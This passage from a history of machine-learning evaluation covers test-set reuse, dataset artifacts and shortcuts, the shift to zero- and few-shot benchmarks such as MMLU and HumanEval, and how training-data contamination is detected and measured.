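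A single model's results can't separate the effect of reusing the old test images from the effect of harder new ones. Comparing many models can help. Later models had more chances to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if reuse caused the drop, but they lost the least. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on the old images and 18 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, the gains were 26.4 and 28.2 points. This is good evidence against the damaging kind of adaptive overfitting, in which gains on the test set don't carry over to other data. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a loss from reuse that is roughly the same for every model.

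The remaining possible explanation was the difficulty of the images. For each ImageNet candidate image, the researchers knew what share of workers had agreed that it showed the named object. They built three test sets with different average agreement, using the same pool of Flickr images and checking each set by hand for wrong labels. On the set with 73 per cent agreement, the closest match to ImageNet's 71 per cent, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. With 85 per cent agreement the drop was 3.2 points, and with 93 per cent the models did 2.1 points better than on the original test. A detail of data cleaning that most papers wouldn't mention could therefore change accuracy by 14 points.

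The first set was much harder than ImageNet even though it matched ImageNet's level of agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained most of this gap in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten votes measure the true level of agreement only roughly, and raw Flickr results contain many more doubtful images than ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered. A Flickr image with seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a doubtful image that scored high by chance. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

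MNIST offered a cleaner test. Its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost, so nobody could have tuned a model on them. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from NIST's original scans, which meant they didn't have to imitate a collection process. They adjusted their image processing until their copies of the known training digits matched MNIST almost pixel for pixel.

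Error rates were slightly higher on the lost digits than on the 10,000 published ones. A version of LeNet-5 went from 0.82 to 1.08 per cent, a nearest-neighbour classifier from 2.95 to 3.19, and the best model from 0.24 to 0.32. The ranking barely changed. Two modern networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, swapped places, but they had been only four errors apart on the old test. The small rise may be only partly due to reuse, since the published digits were not a purely random selection. Nearly half of them came from just 48 Census Bureau employees with very neat handwriting.

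### The Kaggle competitions

All three benchmarks test image classification, and similar networks dominate them. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked at 120 Kaggle competitions with many kinds of data and model. Like Netflix, Kaggle scores entrants on one part of the test set during a competition and uses another part to pick the winner. In most competitions the division is random, so the two parts have the same distribution and a gap between the scores can't be due to a change in the data's source.

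The researchers looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close to equal. Some competitions showed gaps of about one point among the top tenth of submissions. Five competitions had larger average gaps, but one of them did not divide its data randomly, and the others had test sets that were effectively very small. One of these took its roughly 4,000 test items from the brain recordings of only seven people.

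The researchers found signs of mild overfitting. They calculated how often a random division would produce gaps as large as the observed ones, and in many competitions the gaps were larger than chance predicts, especially for top submissions. With 200,000 test items, however, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Kaggle entrants also have a reason to avoid overfitting to the public score that people writing research papers lack, because a model that does so will lose when the private scores come out.

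Language tests gave a similar result. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions for SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension benchmark built on Wikipedia articles. On new Wikipedia questions, they found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of a test set inflates the scores on it. On questions about Amazon reviews, the same models' scores fell by an average of 17.4 points on a 100-point scale, while human scores fell little or not at all.

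### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers don't submit random answers and take majority votes, so the worst case was never likely. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers a more specific explanation, which is that models tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Among 66 ImageNet models, an average pair were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 per cent of the images and all were wrong on 4.7 per cent.

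Similarity helps because when two models succeed and fail on the same images, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy overstates the other's by about as much. Trying both therefore gives a researcher little more opportunity to overfit than trying one. Under the ordinary union bound, 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to within one point. The observed similarity raises that number fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent, it rises to about 100 million.

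Yadav and Bottou add that comparing two models on the same items is much more precise than measuring either one alone. Suppose one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and another misclassifies 170. If 40 of those errors are unique to the first model and 10 are unique to the second, the second is better with 95 per cent confidence, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. The absolute error rates become too uncertain to distinguish the two models after only 50 experiments. A test set can therefore still rank models correctly long after its accuracy figures have become unreliable.

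Publication habits may also have limited overfitting. If researchers only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are unknowingly following roughly the Ladder algorithm. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt found evidence that having many classes also makes overfitting harder, which may matter for ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

Nobody has established how much each of these explanations contributes. Hardt and Recht doubt that model similarity and publication habits are a full explanation, and Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another. It is also unclear why the models were so similar.

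### Rankings on other datasets

Practitioners who choose a type of network from the ImageNet ranking usually train it on other images, so the ranking needs to hold there too. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) fine-tuned 16 ImageNet-trained networks (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) for 12 other image datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.96. This shows that the ranking was useful beyond ImageNet, but it can't rule out adaptive overfitting, since the other datasets were also old and popular.

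For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of ImageNet's size from categories that ImageNet lacks, and used web captions to label the images instead of paying people to check them. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improvement was about as large as it had been there. This is probably the best evidence that the ImageNet competition identified better learning methods and not just models that suited one collection of photographs.

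This stability has limits. On the handwritten digits of the 1990s, support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, did about as well as neural networks. According to *Datasets*, that was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. On ImageNet, which has far more images and classes, neural networks were clearly better, so the digit results did not predict which method would work better on photographs.

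### Quirks on both sides of the split

If every photograph of a cow in a dataset has grass in it, a model can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. With a random split, the cows in the test set are also on grass, so the model still scores well. Testing it on new photographs from the same source won't reveal the problem either.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, showed how distinctive image datasets are. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular vision datasets and trained a simple classifier to say which dataset an image came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time on new images, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The datasets were all supposed to represent the visual world, so ideally the classifier would have done no better than guessing.

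To check whether the differences mattered, they also trained classifiers on one dataset to find cars and people, then tested them on others. For recognising pictures with cars, average performance on the other datasets was roughly half what it was on the dataset used for training. A matched test would have shown only the better figure. The experiment measured how far performance fell, but it couldn't show which quirks were responsible.

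Bigger datasets still have the quirks. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the guessing game with three very large and varied collections of web images. A modern network identified which collection an image came from 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

In language data, researchers could often see the quirk itself. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Nobody should be able to give the right answer without reading the premise.

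Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67 per cent of the SNLI test right, while always choosing the most common answer would get only 34 per cent. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got about 53 per cent. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had used shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added a word like "nobody" or "no". To write a true one, they made the caption vaguer, for example by replacing a specific animal with "an animal". To write one that might be true, they added a detail such as a purpose.

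When the researchers removed the test items that this classifier got right, three of the strongest models of the time lost about 14 or 15 points each on SNLI. Some of that loss is to be expected, since removing the items a weak classifier can answer will make almost any test harder. But a classifier that never sees the premise cannot be doing inference, so its 67 per cent accuracy shows how much of the test a model could pass without inference.

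### A test designed to catch a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built around a suspected shortcut. A model might answer "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This works for many ordinary pairs, but "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them.

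The best of the four models trained on MultiNLI was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of general text. It scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own matched test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but where it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, much worse than guessing.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same MultiNLI data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, but accuracy on HANS pairs that just swap the subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The matched test therefore could not show whether a model had learned anything about word order.

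These results are for models from 2018 and 2019, and later models did better. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* that more heavily pretrained models such as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, relied much less on the shortcut. They traced the improvement to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When they removed those examples, the advantage of pretraining largely disappeared.

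### Linzen's objection and the reply to it

By 2020, laboratories usually pretrained a language model on as much text as they liked, fine-tuned it on a benchmark's training set, and tested it on the matching test set. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) argued that this practice was steering research in the wrong direction.

The benchmarks placed no limits on pretraining. BERT had learned from about 3.3 billion words, and its successors from many times more. A common estimate for a 13-year-old is under 100 million. If a new model beat BERT after training on ten times as much text, the scores could not show whether it was a better learner. The ranking favoured laboratories that could afford the most text and computing power, and did not reward learning from less. All the models still used the benchmark's own training set, but it had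 become a tiny part of what they learned from.

Linzen's other reason was that the test set matched the training data. A model fine-tuned on enough examples can learn statistical patterns peculiar to the dataset, which then raise its test score. People can say whether one sentence implies another without first seeing hundreds of thousands of practice examples from the test's makers.

He proposed that researchers use test sets that come with no training set, so that no one could fine-tune a model on their quirks. Everyone would pretrain on the same corpus, closer in size to what a person hears and reads. The BabyLM competition later put this idea into practice. The training and test data would deliberately no longer match, but models would again share a training set, a practice that pretraining had made less common.

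A weakness of tests from another source is that they may require skills nobody could learn from the training data, as Godbole and Jia (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. A model that relies on the shortcut is right on 89 per cent of these examples, so the training data provided only a weak signal for learning anything better. Its failure on HANS might therefore be due to the data rather than the learning method.

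Further training can help show whether the model or its training data is to blame for a failure. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like examples to the training data, the models improved greatly on HANS. BERT could evidently learn the distinction but had not learned it from MultiNLI. If a model still fails after training on suitable examples, it is more reasonable to blame the model. Either way, anyone using a model trained only on MultiNLI needs to know that it confuses who thanked whom.

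Godbole and Jia propose splitting an existing dataset in a way that makes a harder test. They used GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, to estimate how likely each sentence was, then trained models on the likely sentences and tested them on the unlikely ones. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI was 90.5 per cent with a random split and 82.4 per cent with this one. On a task of turning questions into database commands, they also made sure that every command in the test had appeared in training, so that no model would fail simply because it had never seen a command. Such a split doesn't change how people wrote the examples, so any habits that the SNLI workers had will still appear in both the training and test sets.

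Judging whether a test is fair in this sense requires knowing what was in the training data. McCoy and colleagues could count those 261 examples because MultiNLI is public. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-2, because the company released the model but not its training text.

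## 2018 to 2022: pretrained language models and tests without a training set

Linzen proposed in 2020 that tests should come without training sets. OpenAI had already been testing language models that way for a year. Laboratories made the change for their own reasons, and they never adopted the other half of his plan, which was to train models on a common corpus.

### A training set for every task

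The leading language benchmark of 2018 still gave every task its own training set. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets, including MultiNLI and a task derived from SQuAD. The largest had 393,000 training examples and the smallest 634. Entrants trained a model, ran it on the test items and uploaded its answers to a website for scoring.

The small training sets were deliberate. A model can't learn much English from 634 examples, so the benchmark favoured models that had learned it elsewhere. Its makers also tolerated some mismatch between training and test data. MultiNLI's test set included genres that its training set lacked. In another task, the two possible answers were equally common in the training set, but one of them was correct for 65 per cent of the test items.

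GLUE also contained about 1,100 sentence pairs that had no training set. Its makers wrote them to find out which features of language, such as double negation, a model handled badly. They warned that the pairs were meant for analysis, not as a benchmark, because inference has no natural source of examples and a score on hand-picked ones wouldn't predict performance elsewhere. But the pairs were free of the quirks found in SNLI. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis got 33 to 36 per cent of them right, about the same as guessing.

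Pretraining followed by fine-tuning soon dominated GLUE. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the successor benchmark, reports that the best GLUE baseline with neither multitask training nor pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. BERT scored 80.2, and by July 2019 the record was 88.4. On RTE, an inference task with 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56 per cent to 86.3 per cent. RTE's training set had not changed, so most of the improvement must have come from what the models had learned from other text.

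The record was above the human score of 87.1, but people had reached that score with far less training. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. BERT performed poorly when they trained it on similarly little data.

SuperGLUE had eight harder tasks, one with just 250 training examples. As late as 2019, this major language benchmark still required every task to have existing public training data.

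### GPT-2 without the training sets

That same year, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI questioned the arrangement itself in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. They agreed that testing on i.i.d. held-out examples had served well for building "narrow experts", but suspected that training on a single task with data from a single source was a major reason such systems failed on unfamiliar inputs.

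GPT-2 learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in WebText, a collection of about eight million web pages. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI chose pages whose links on the discussion site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. Earlier researchers had got their best results on a reasoning test by training on the web pages most similar to it. Radford's team rejected that approach because they didn't want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform.

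GPT-2's developers hoped the model would pick up tasks from examples that occur naturally on the web. A news story may quote a politician in French and then translate the quotation, so a model that predicts the story well has to learn a little translation. To get a summary, the developers added "TL;DR:" after an article, as web users do before a short version of a long post. Without that cue, the summaries scored 6.4 points lower.

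This is zero-shot evaluation, in which the model gets at most an instruction and no fine-tuning for the test. GPT-2's prompts for translation and factual questions were exceptions, since they included a few solved examples. The tests closest to GPT-2's training were older language-modelling benchmarks, which score how well a model predicts a given text, usually by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

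| Dataset | Previous best perplexity | GPT-2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (final words of passages) | 99.8 | 8.6 |
| Penn Treebank (old newspaper text) | 46.5 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.1 | 18.3 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word (news sentences) | 21.8 | 42.2 |

GPT-2 beat the previous best on seven of eight language modeling datasets without training on any of their training sets. Its gains were large on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have only one or two million training tokens. It did much worse than the previous best on One Billion Word, which has the largest training set and whose sentences are shuffled, so a model can't use the preceding sentence as context. A general corpus could evidently replace a small training set drawn from the same source as the test set, but not yet a very large one.

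On other tasks, the results were mostly poor. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. It did as well as three of four older systems that had trained on CoQA's 127,000 examples, but people score about 89, and a fine-tuned BERT was close to that. GPT-2 answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able".

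### Overlap with the web and overlap with the training part

A training set of eight million web pages may contain benchmark test data. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from their training set, WebText, because so many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. To measure the remaining overlap, they calculated the share of each test set's eight-token sequences that also appeared in WebText, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For comparison, they calculated the same overlap between each test set and its benchmark's own training set.

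| Test set | Overlap with its own training part | Overlap with WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| enwik8 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| text8 | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| One Billion Word | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Average | 5.9% | 3.2% |

Four of the six test sets shared more text with their own training sets than with GPT-2's corpus. Some of these matches were common phrases, but others were real duplicates. One of the 60 test articles in WikiText-103 was also in its training set. Grother had warned about such copies in 1993, but the makers of these benchmarks had not checked for them thoroughly.

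The overlap with WebText raised GPT-2's scores slightly. About 15 per cent of CoQA's news passages were in WebText, and GPT-2 did about 3 points better on them, which added at most one point to its overall score. Excluding every LAMBADA item with any overlap lowered its accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. On this evidence, GPT-2's test items were about as unseen as those in an ordinary benchmark of the time. But the method finds only exact repetition, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

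### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distinguished three ways of testing a model without fine-tuning it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains no solved examples. One-shot evaluation allows one, and few-shot evaluation, which became standard, typically uses 10 to 100.

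The solved examples were usually chosen at random from each benchmark's own training set. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task and averaged 71.8, while a large version of BERT, fine-tuned on all 125,000 training examples, scored 69.0. But the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. On a task that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

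OpenAI could have fine-tuned GPT-3, and the paper calls this a promising direction for future work. Brown and colleagues chose not to, partly because fine-tuning would need a large labelled dataset for each new task and partly because a fine-tuned model can exploit a dataset's quirks, for which they cited the HANS and SNLI findings. They also thought testing without fine-tuning allowed a fairer comparison with people, who usually need only an instruction or an example or two.

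What a model gets from examples in a prompt is not obvious. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2 per cent zero-shot to 86.4 per cent with fill-in-the-blank examples. The examples showed that the answer is always a single word that ends the sentence, information the model could not get any other way. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

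### A filter that failed on books

GPT-3's corpus was far larger than WebText and included Wikipedia, two collections of books and a great deal of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI tried to remove the test items before training. A program searched the corpus for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, then deleted the run and about 200 characters around it. It ignored runs found in more than ten documents, because most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

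The filter had a bug that made it miss overlaps in long documents such as books. The researchers found the bug after training the model, and retraining would have cost too much, so they measured how the overlaps affected its scores. They marked a test item as "dirty" if it shared a run of words (8 to 13 for most tasks) with the corpus, then compared GPT-3's score on the clean items with its score on all of them.

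In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items were dirty, but the clean score was usually nearly the same as the full score. Many of the matches were harmless. Over 90 per cent of the items in three reading-comprehension tests were dirty, but for every item the researchers checked by hand, the corpus contained the passage and not the questions or answers.

The corpus contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the dirty items may have been easier. Brown and colleagues couldn't prove this, and they marked the Winograd and PIQA results with an asterisk. They left out four Wikipedia-based language-modelling tests and a test built from children's books,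 because the corpus contained almost all of their text.

The comparison works only if clean and dirty items are equally difficult, as the paper acknowledges. Some tests also have very few clean items, such as the reading test QuAC, where only 38 of 7,353 were clean. GPT-3 scored 54.1 on those and 44.3 overall, but Hoeffding's margin for 38 items is 22 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

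Removing duplicates from an ordinary train-test split takes very little work. But the benchmarks were already on the web when OpenAI collected its corpus, and only OpenAI could search that corpus for overlaps. By the time it found them, it could no longer afford to retrain the model. Outsiders had to wait for methods that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

### Three benchmarks built for pretrained models

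Researchers mostly tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on benchmarks that came with training sets, but didn't use those sets to train the models. They then began building benchmarks without one. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Each subject has at least 100 test questions and just five solved ones to put in the prompt. The benchmark also includes 1,540 questions for choosing settings.

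Hendrycks and colleagues explain their reasoning in a passage headed "The Internet as a Training Set". They argue that people learn law mainly by reading and listening, not from thousands of practice questions. American law has a 164-volume encyclopaedia, but fewer than 5,000 questions from the multistate bar exam were available. They present their design as a deliberate break with "identically distributed training and test sets". They also tried the older approach on their law questions, fine-tuning RoBERTa on about 2,000 extra examples. It got 32.8 per cent right, where guessing gets 25. Further pretraining on 1.6 million case summaries raised this only to 36.1. The experiment supports their point that practice questions alone teach little law, though RoBERTa is a small model, so the result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning could work.

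Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. If GPT-3 had memorised the questions, their wording should have been unusually predictable to it in the subjects where it scored highest. Instead, it tended to score lower in subjects where the wording was more predictable. This suggested that it had not memorised the wording, although comparing whole subjects could miss a few hundred memorised questions. The researchers also noted that their sources often printed questions and answers on separate pages.

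*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT models on code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to make a model called Codex. They wrote new problems because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. More than ten projects, for instance, contained solutions to problems from a competition site that also supplied part of APPS, a benchmark with 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems.

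Each problem describes a short function and comes with tests, 7.7 on average, that a correct program must pass. There is no reference answer to match, since many different programs can be correct. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, the researchers generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and averaged this over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

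C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 20 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10 per cent and pass@10 is about 66 per cent. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 70.2 per cent with 100, while GPT-3 solved none.

Writing problems by hand kept HumanEval small. Hoeffding's margin for 164 problems is almost 11 points, compared with about 1 point for MMLU. Writing them by hand also protected the test only temporarily, because Chen and colleagues published the problems, with solutions, on GitHub, where OpenAI had gathered Codex's training data. Any developer who later copied GitHub without a filter would copy HumanEval too.

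BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark from 2022, used a canary string to help developers keep its test items out of their training data. As the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* explains, the benchmark's files and discussions of it were supposed to contain this unique string of characters. Developers could search their corpus for the string and drop every document that contained it. This is much easier than comparing billions of documents with thousands of test items, but it depends on every developer running the filter and on everyone who copies a task also copying the string.

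BIG-bench's stated purpose was to probe large language models and "extrapolate their future capabilities", but some copies still included a training split. In a version listed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, a task on understanding narratives has 2,400 examples labeled "train" and 600 labeled "validation".

The number of examples that a model could learn from had fallen a long way:

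| Test | Examples of the task | How models used them |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 2018 | 634 to 393,000 per task | Fine-tuning |
| SuperGLUE, 2019 | 250 to 101,000 per task | Fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, 2020 | 32 per task | In the prompt |
| MMLU, 2020 | 5 per subject | In the prompt |
| HumanEval, 2021 | None | |

### What forced the separation and what only encouraged it

BERT learned from general text, but researchers still fine-tuned it on GLUE's training sets and tested it on the matching test sets, so the move to general text does not by itself explain why later tests came without training sets. Training on general corpora did mean that models no longer shared a common training set and that researchers could not be sure the test items were unseen, but both were already true of GLUE while its tests still came with training sets.

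A better explanation for the move to tests without training sets is that people began using one model for many tasks. No one can prepare a training set for every request that people might put into words. And if researchers fine-tune a separate copy for each test, they measure models that no user will see. To learn how the general model performs, they have to test it without fine-tuning. They could still have compared learning methods by fine-tuning every model on the same examples.

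Benchmarks were separated from training data before developers began keeping that data secret, so secrecy can't have been the original cause. Brown and colleagues published the composition of GPT-3's corpus (60 per cent of the training mix was Common Crawl) and had full access to it, so they could have held out any part for testing. They still tested GPT-3 mainly on benchmarks from elsewhere. But secrecy makes the separation hard to reverse. As Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw in training, so they can't draw a matched test set from the same data.

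The cost of expert questions ruled out a proper training set in some fields but only made it convenient to omit one in others. There weren't enough bar exam questions to train on, so a law test had to do without a proper training set. Programming problems were plentiful, as APPS shows, but HumanEval used newly written ones because the old ones had leaked. In either field, a few hundred good questions are enough for a rough test, while a training set needs thousands.

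Some researchers also wanted to test abilities that nobody had trained for, which ruled out giving entrants a training set. Brown and colleagues invented arithmetic and word-scrambling tasks for this purpose. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right. Only 17 of the 2,000 sums appeared in its training text in the formats the researchers searched for, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. It was therefore probably calculating and not just recalling. But the web is full of arithmetic, so the ability was untrained only in the sense that nobody had trained for it on purpose. FLAN and T0, two models from 2021, allowed a stricter check because their developers held out whole groups of tasks from fine-tuning.

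So separate tests were strictly necessary only for evaluating a general-purpose model as it is, on tasks that may have no training data. The other motives made separation easier or more appealing. Separation also had benefits. MMLU covers 57 subjects, most of which would never have had a training set of their own. Models could no longer learn a dataset's quirks from thousands of its examples, although Brown and colleagues note that they can still pick up misleading patterns common across the web. Comparisons with people also became fairer, because a model given a handful of examples is in much the same position as Nangia and Bowman's volunteers.

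### The old split survives as validation loss

Developers never stopped splitting their data. They hold out part of the pretraining corpus and measure how well the model predicts it. The result is the validation loss. For a held-out text of T tokens, it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all T tokens. Perplexity is e^L, so a perplexity of 20.5 corresponds to a loss of about 3.02.

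The held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, and developers can check that it is unseen. OpenAI removed near-duplicate documents from GPT-3's corpus partly to keep this measurement honest. The difference between training and validation loss is therefore a true generalisation gap. For GPT-3, it grew only minimally with model size and training time, so the model was not simply memorising its corpus. (Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because the loss on a token has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens aren't independent.)

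Validation loss is also unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. In the general form

L(x) = L∞ + A · x^(−α)

x is the resource that grows, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and α sets how fast it falls. Brown and colleagues followed the trend over a further hundredfold increase in computing power and found only small deviations. Developers can therefore train small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a law is a local fit to measurements and not a universal theorem, since the slope can differ between settings. There is no settled explanation for it either. One popular idea, according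 to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is that the data already contain power laws, for example because some skills are needed far more often than others.

Although the loss is a well-behaved measure, developers advertise MMLU scores instead, partly because the loss depends on the text. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained identical small models on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on One Billion Word, which consists of news from 2011. Models trained on later pages did worse because those pages resembled the old news less, even though the learning method was no worse. Similarly, two companies that each report the loss on their own held-out text are reporting results on different tests, and almost any model will get a low loss on a corpus full of repetitive pages.

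The loss per token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a document the same probability, with a total loss of 300. If one tokeniser cuts the document into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the losses per token are 3 and 2, and the perplexities are about 20 and 7. This difference is realistic, since Chen and colleagues reduced the number of tokens in code by about 30 per cent when they added tokens for runs of spaces to build Codex. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes, as Radford and colleagues did for GPT-2, solves this problem, but no such conversion can correct for a different corpus.

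Even if losses were perfectly comparable, a customer could not tell from them what a model can do. Chen and colleagues found that their models' loss on held-out GitHub code was proportional to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters, so it fell by about 26 per cent for every tenfold increase in size. Their model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2 per cent of HumanEval and the one with 12 billion solved 28.8 per cent, which nobody could have worked out from the trend in loss.

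The mismatch was more striking on MMLU. GPT-3's loss fell smoothly as model size increased, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, while the largest scored 43.9 per cent. Brown and colleagues had considered whether a falling loss might only mean that a model had learned spurious details of its training corpus, and they cited the improvement on separate benchmarks as evidence against this.

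## Since 2020: checking whether a model has already seen the test

Only OpenAI could search GPT-3's training text for benchmark questions, so outsiders had to rely on its account of the overlap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 30 developers disclosed about one leading model each, using results released before September 2024. Only nine models had enough public information to judge the overlap. Four of them had open training data, which anyone can search, and the other five, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, came with the developer's analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2 were among the 21 without enough information. The count of nine is generous, because the survey did not assess the quality of the developers' methods.

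### How much seen questions add to a score

Let s be the share of test questions that a model has seen, a its accuracy on those questions and b its accuracy on the rest. Then

score = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a model has seen 20 per cent of the questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but only 60 per cent of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 per cent. If the seen questions are no easier than the rest, exposure has added 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 7 points, enough to put the model ahead of an uncontaminated one that scores 65 per cent. The same exposure adds only one point for a model that gets 90 per cent of unseen questions right, so weaker models have more to gain.

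Nobody can work out s or a from the final score, and a varies widely. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately contaminated models. Intensive contamination raised accuracy by 1.9 to 78.7 points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

### Copies, paraphrases, translations and derived problems

GSM8k is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. One of them begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages he writes in a year. A training corpus could contain this problem in several forms:

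| Form | What the training text might contain |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The problem as published, with or without its solution |
| Paraphrase | Twice every week, James sends each of two friends a three-page letter. |
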